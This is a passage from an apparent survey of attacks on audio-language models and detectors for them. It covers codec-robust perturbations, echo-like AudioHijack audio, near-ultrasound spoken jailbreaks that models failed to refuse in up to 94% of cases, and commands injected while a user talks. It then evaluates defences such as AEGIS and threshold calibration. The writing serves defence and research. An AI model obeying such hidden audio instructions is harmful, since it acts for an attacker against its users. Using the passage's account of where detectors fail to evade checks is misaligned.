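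Compression is even less reliable. *Codec-Robust Attacks on Audio LLMs* reports an average success rate of 85.5% for its attack after Opus compression at moderate bitrates, while an ordinary perturbation prepared for the same compression never exceeded 26%. About 88% of the attack's energy lies below 4,000 hertz, where codecs preserve the most detail, so a detector that looks for high-frequency noise would also have less to find. Messaging apps and internet calls already compress audio before it reaches the model, so an attack that works through them has already survived one codec.

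AudioHijack poses a different difficulty for audio classifiers because the spectrum of its output looks much like that of a recording made in an echoing room, while ordinary added perturbations leave visible patches of noise. A classifier trained to recognise the artificial echo could easily raise false alarms on recordings made in real bathrooms and stairwells.

Some attacks cause no transcription error for a detector to find. In *Sirens' Whisper*, Ling, Hu and colleagues (2026) hid spoken jailbreaks in near-ultrasound, which people can't hear but a microphone's distortion turns back into speech. Commercial models failed to refuse in up to 94% of cases. The recording that reaches the software contains an ordinary spoken request, so every recogniser should transcribe it in much the same way, and a filter that preserves speech will preserve the attack. The ultrasound lies between 17,000 and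 22,000 hertz, far above the 8,000 hertz limit of the audio that recognisers usually receive. A detector would therefore have to look for it on the device, before the software reduces the sampling rate.

These checks take little compute and are still worth running as a first filter, because many attackers will reuse published methods that add ordinary noise. A company shouldn't rely on them to protect a model that can move money or send email.

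### Detectors built for audio-language models

The survey *Investigating Vulnerabilities and Defenses Against Audio-Visual Attacks* (June 2025) found no defences against jailbreaks for models that take sound and video. The usual substitute was a text filter. *AudioJailbreak* (2025) tested Llama-Guard-3, Meta's classifier for unsafe text, which caught many of the attacks in which the attacker controls the whole request but had a high false positive rate.

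Several detectors designed for voice have appeared since. *VoiceSHIELD-Small* (2026) describes a model that transcribes speech and flags malicious requests at the same time. This suits attacks in which the harmful words are present in the audio and the recogniser transcribes them correctly. *Piggybacking on Perception* (2026) deals with spoken commands that an attacker plays while the user is talking. Its defence cannot rely on knowing the user's voice, because many people may share one assistant and an attacker can imitate a voice. The assistant may ask the user for confirmation in uncertain cases.

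*AEGIS* (2026) is closer to the detectors that read a recogniser's activations, since it uses signals from inside the audio-language model. The evaluation covers six models and 3,800 adversarial recordings from three collections, including altered audio, requests in several languages and conversations between several speakers. It also measures how often the protected model refuses harmless requests, which many tests of audio detectors leave out. The harmless requests come from XSTest, a set of questions that resemble dangerous ones but are safe to answer, and a speech synthesiser reads them aloud. This is a demanding test of whether the wording causes false alarms, but it doesn't cover accents, cheap microphones or a television in the background.

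Experience with text models suggests that this gap matters. In *Beyond AUROC*, Tehabsim, Al-Housani and colleagues (2026) tested four jailbreak detectors that use a language model's internal signals, on four models and twelve families of attack. They set each detector's threshold on curated harmless prompts to keep false positives within a chosen rate. On real users' prompts, the detectors often exceeded that rate. Resetting the thresholds controlled false alarms better, but some detectors with a high AUROC then caught few attacks from certain families. The study involved no audio, but sound varies in more ways than text, so a company that wanted to use the attention detector would be wise to set its threshold on the meetings, music and echoing rooms that its customers record.
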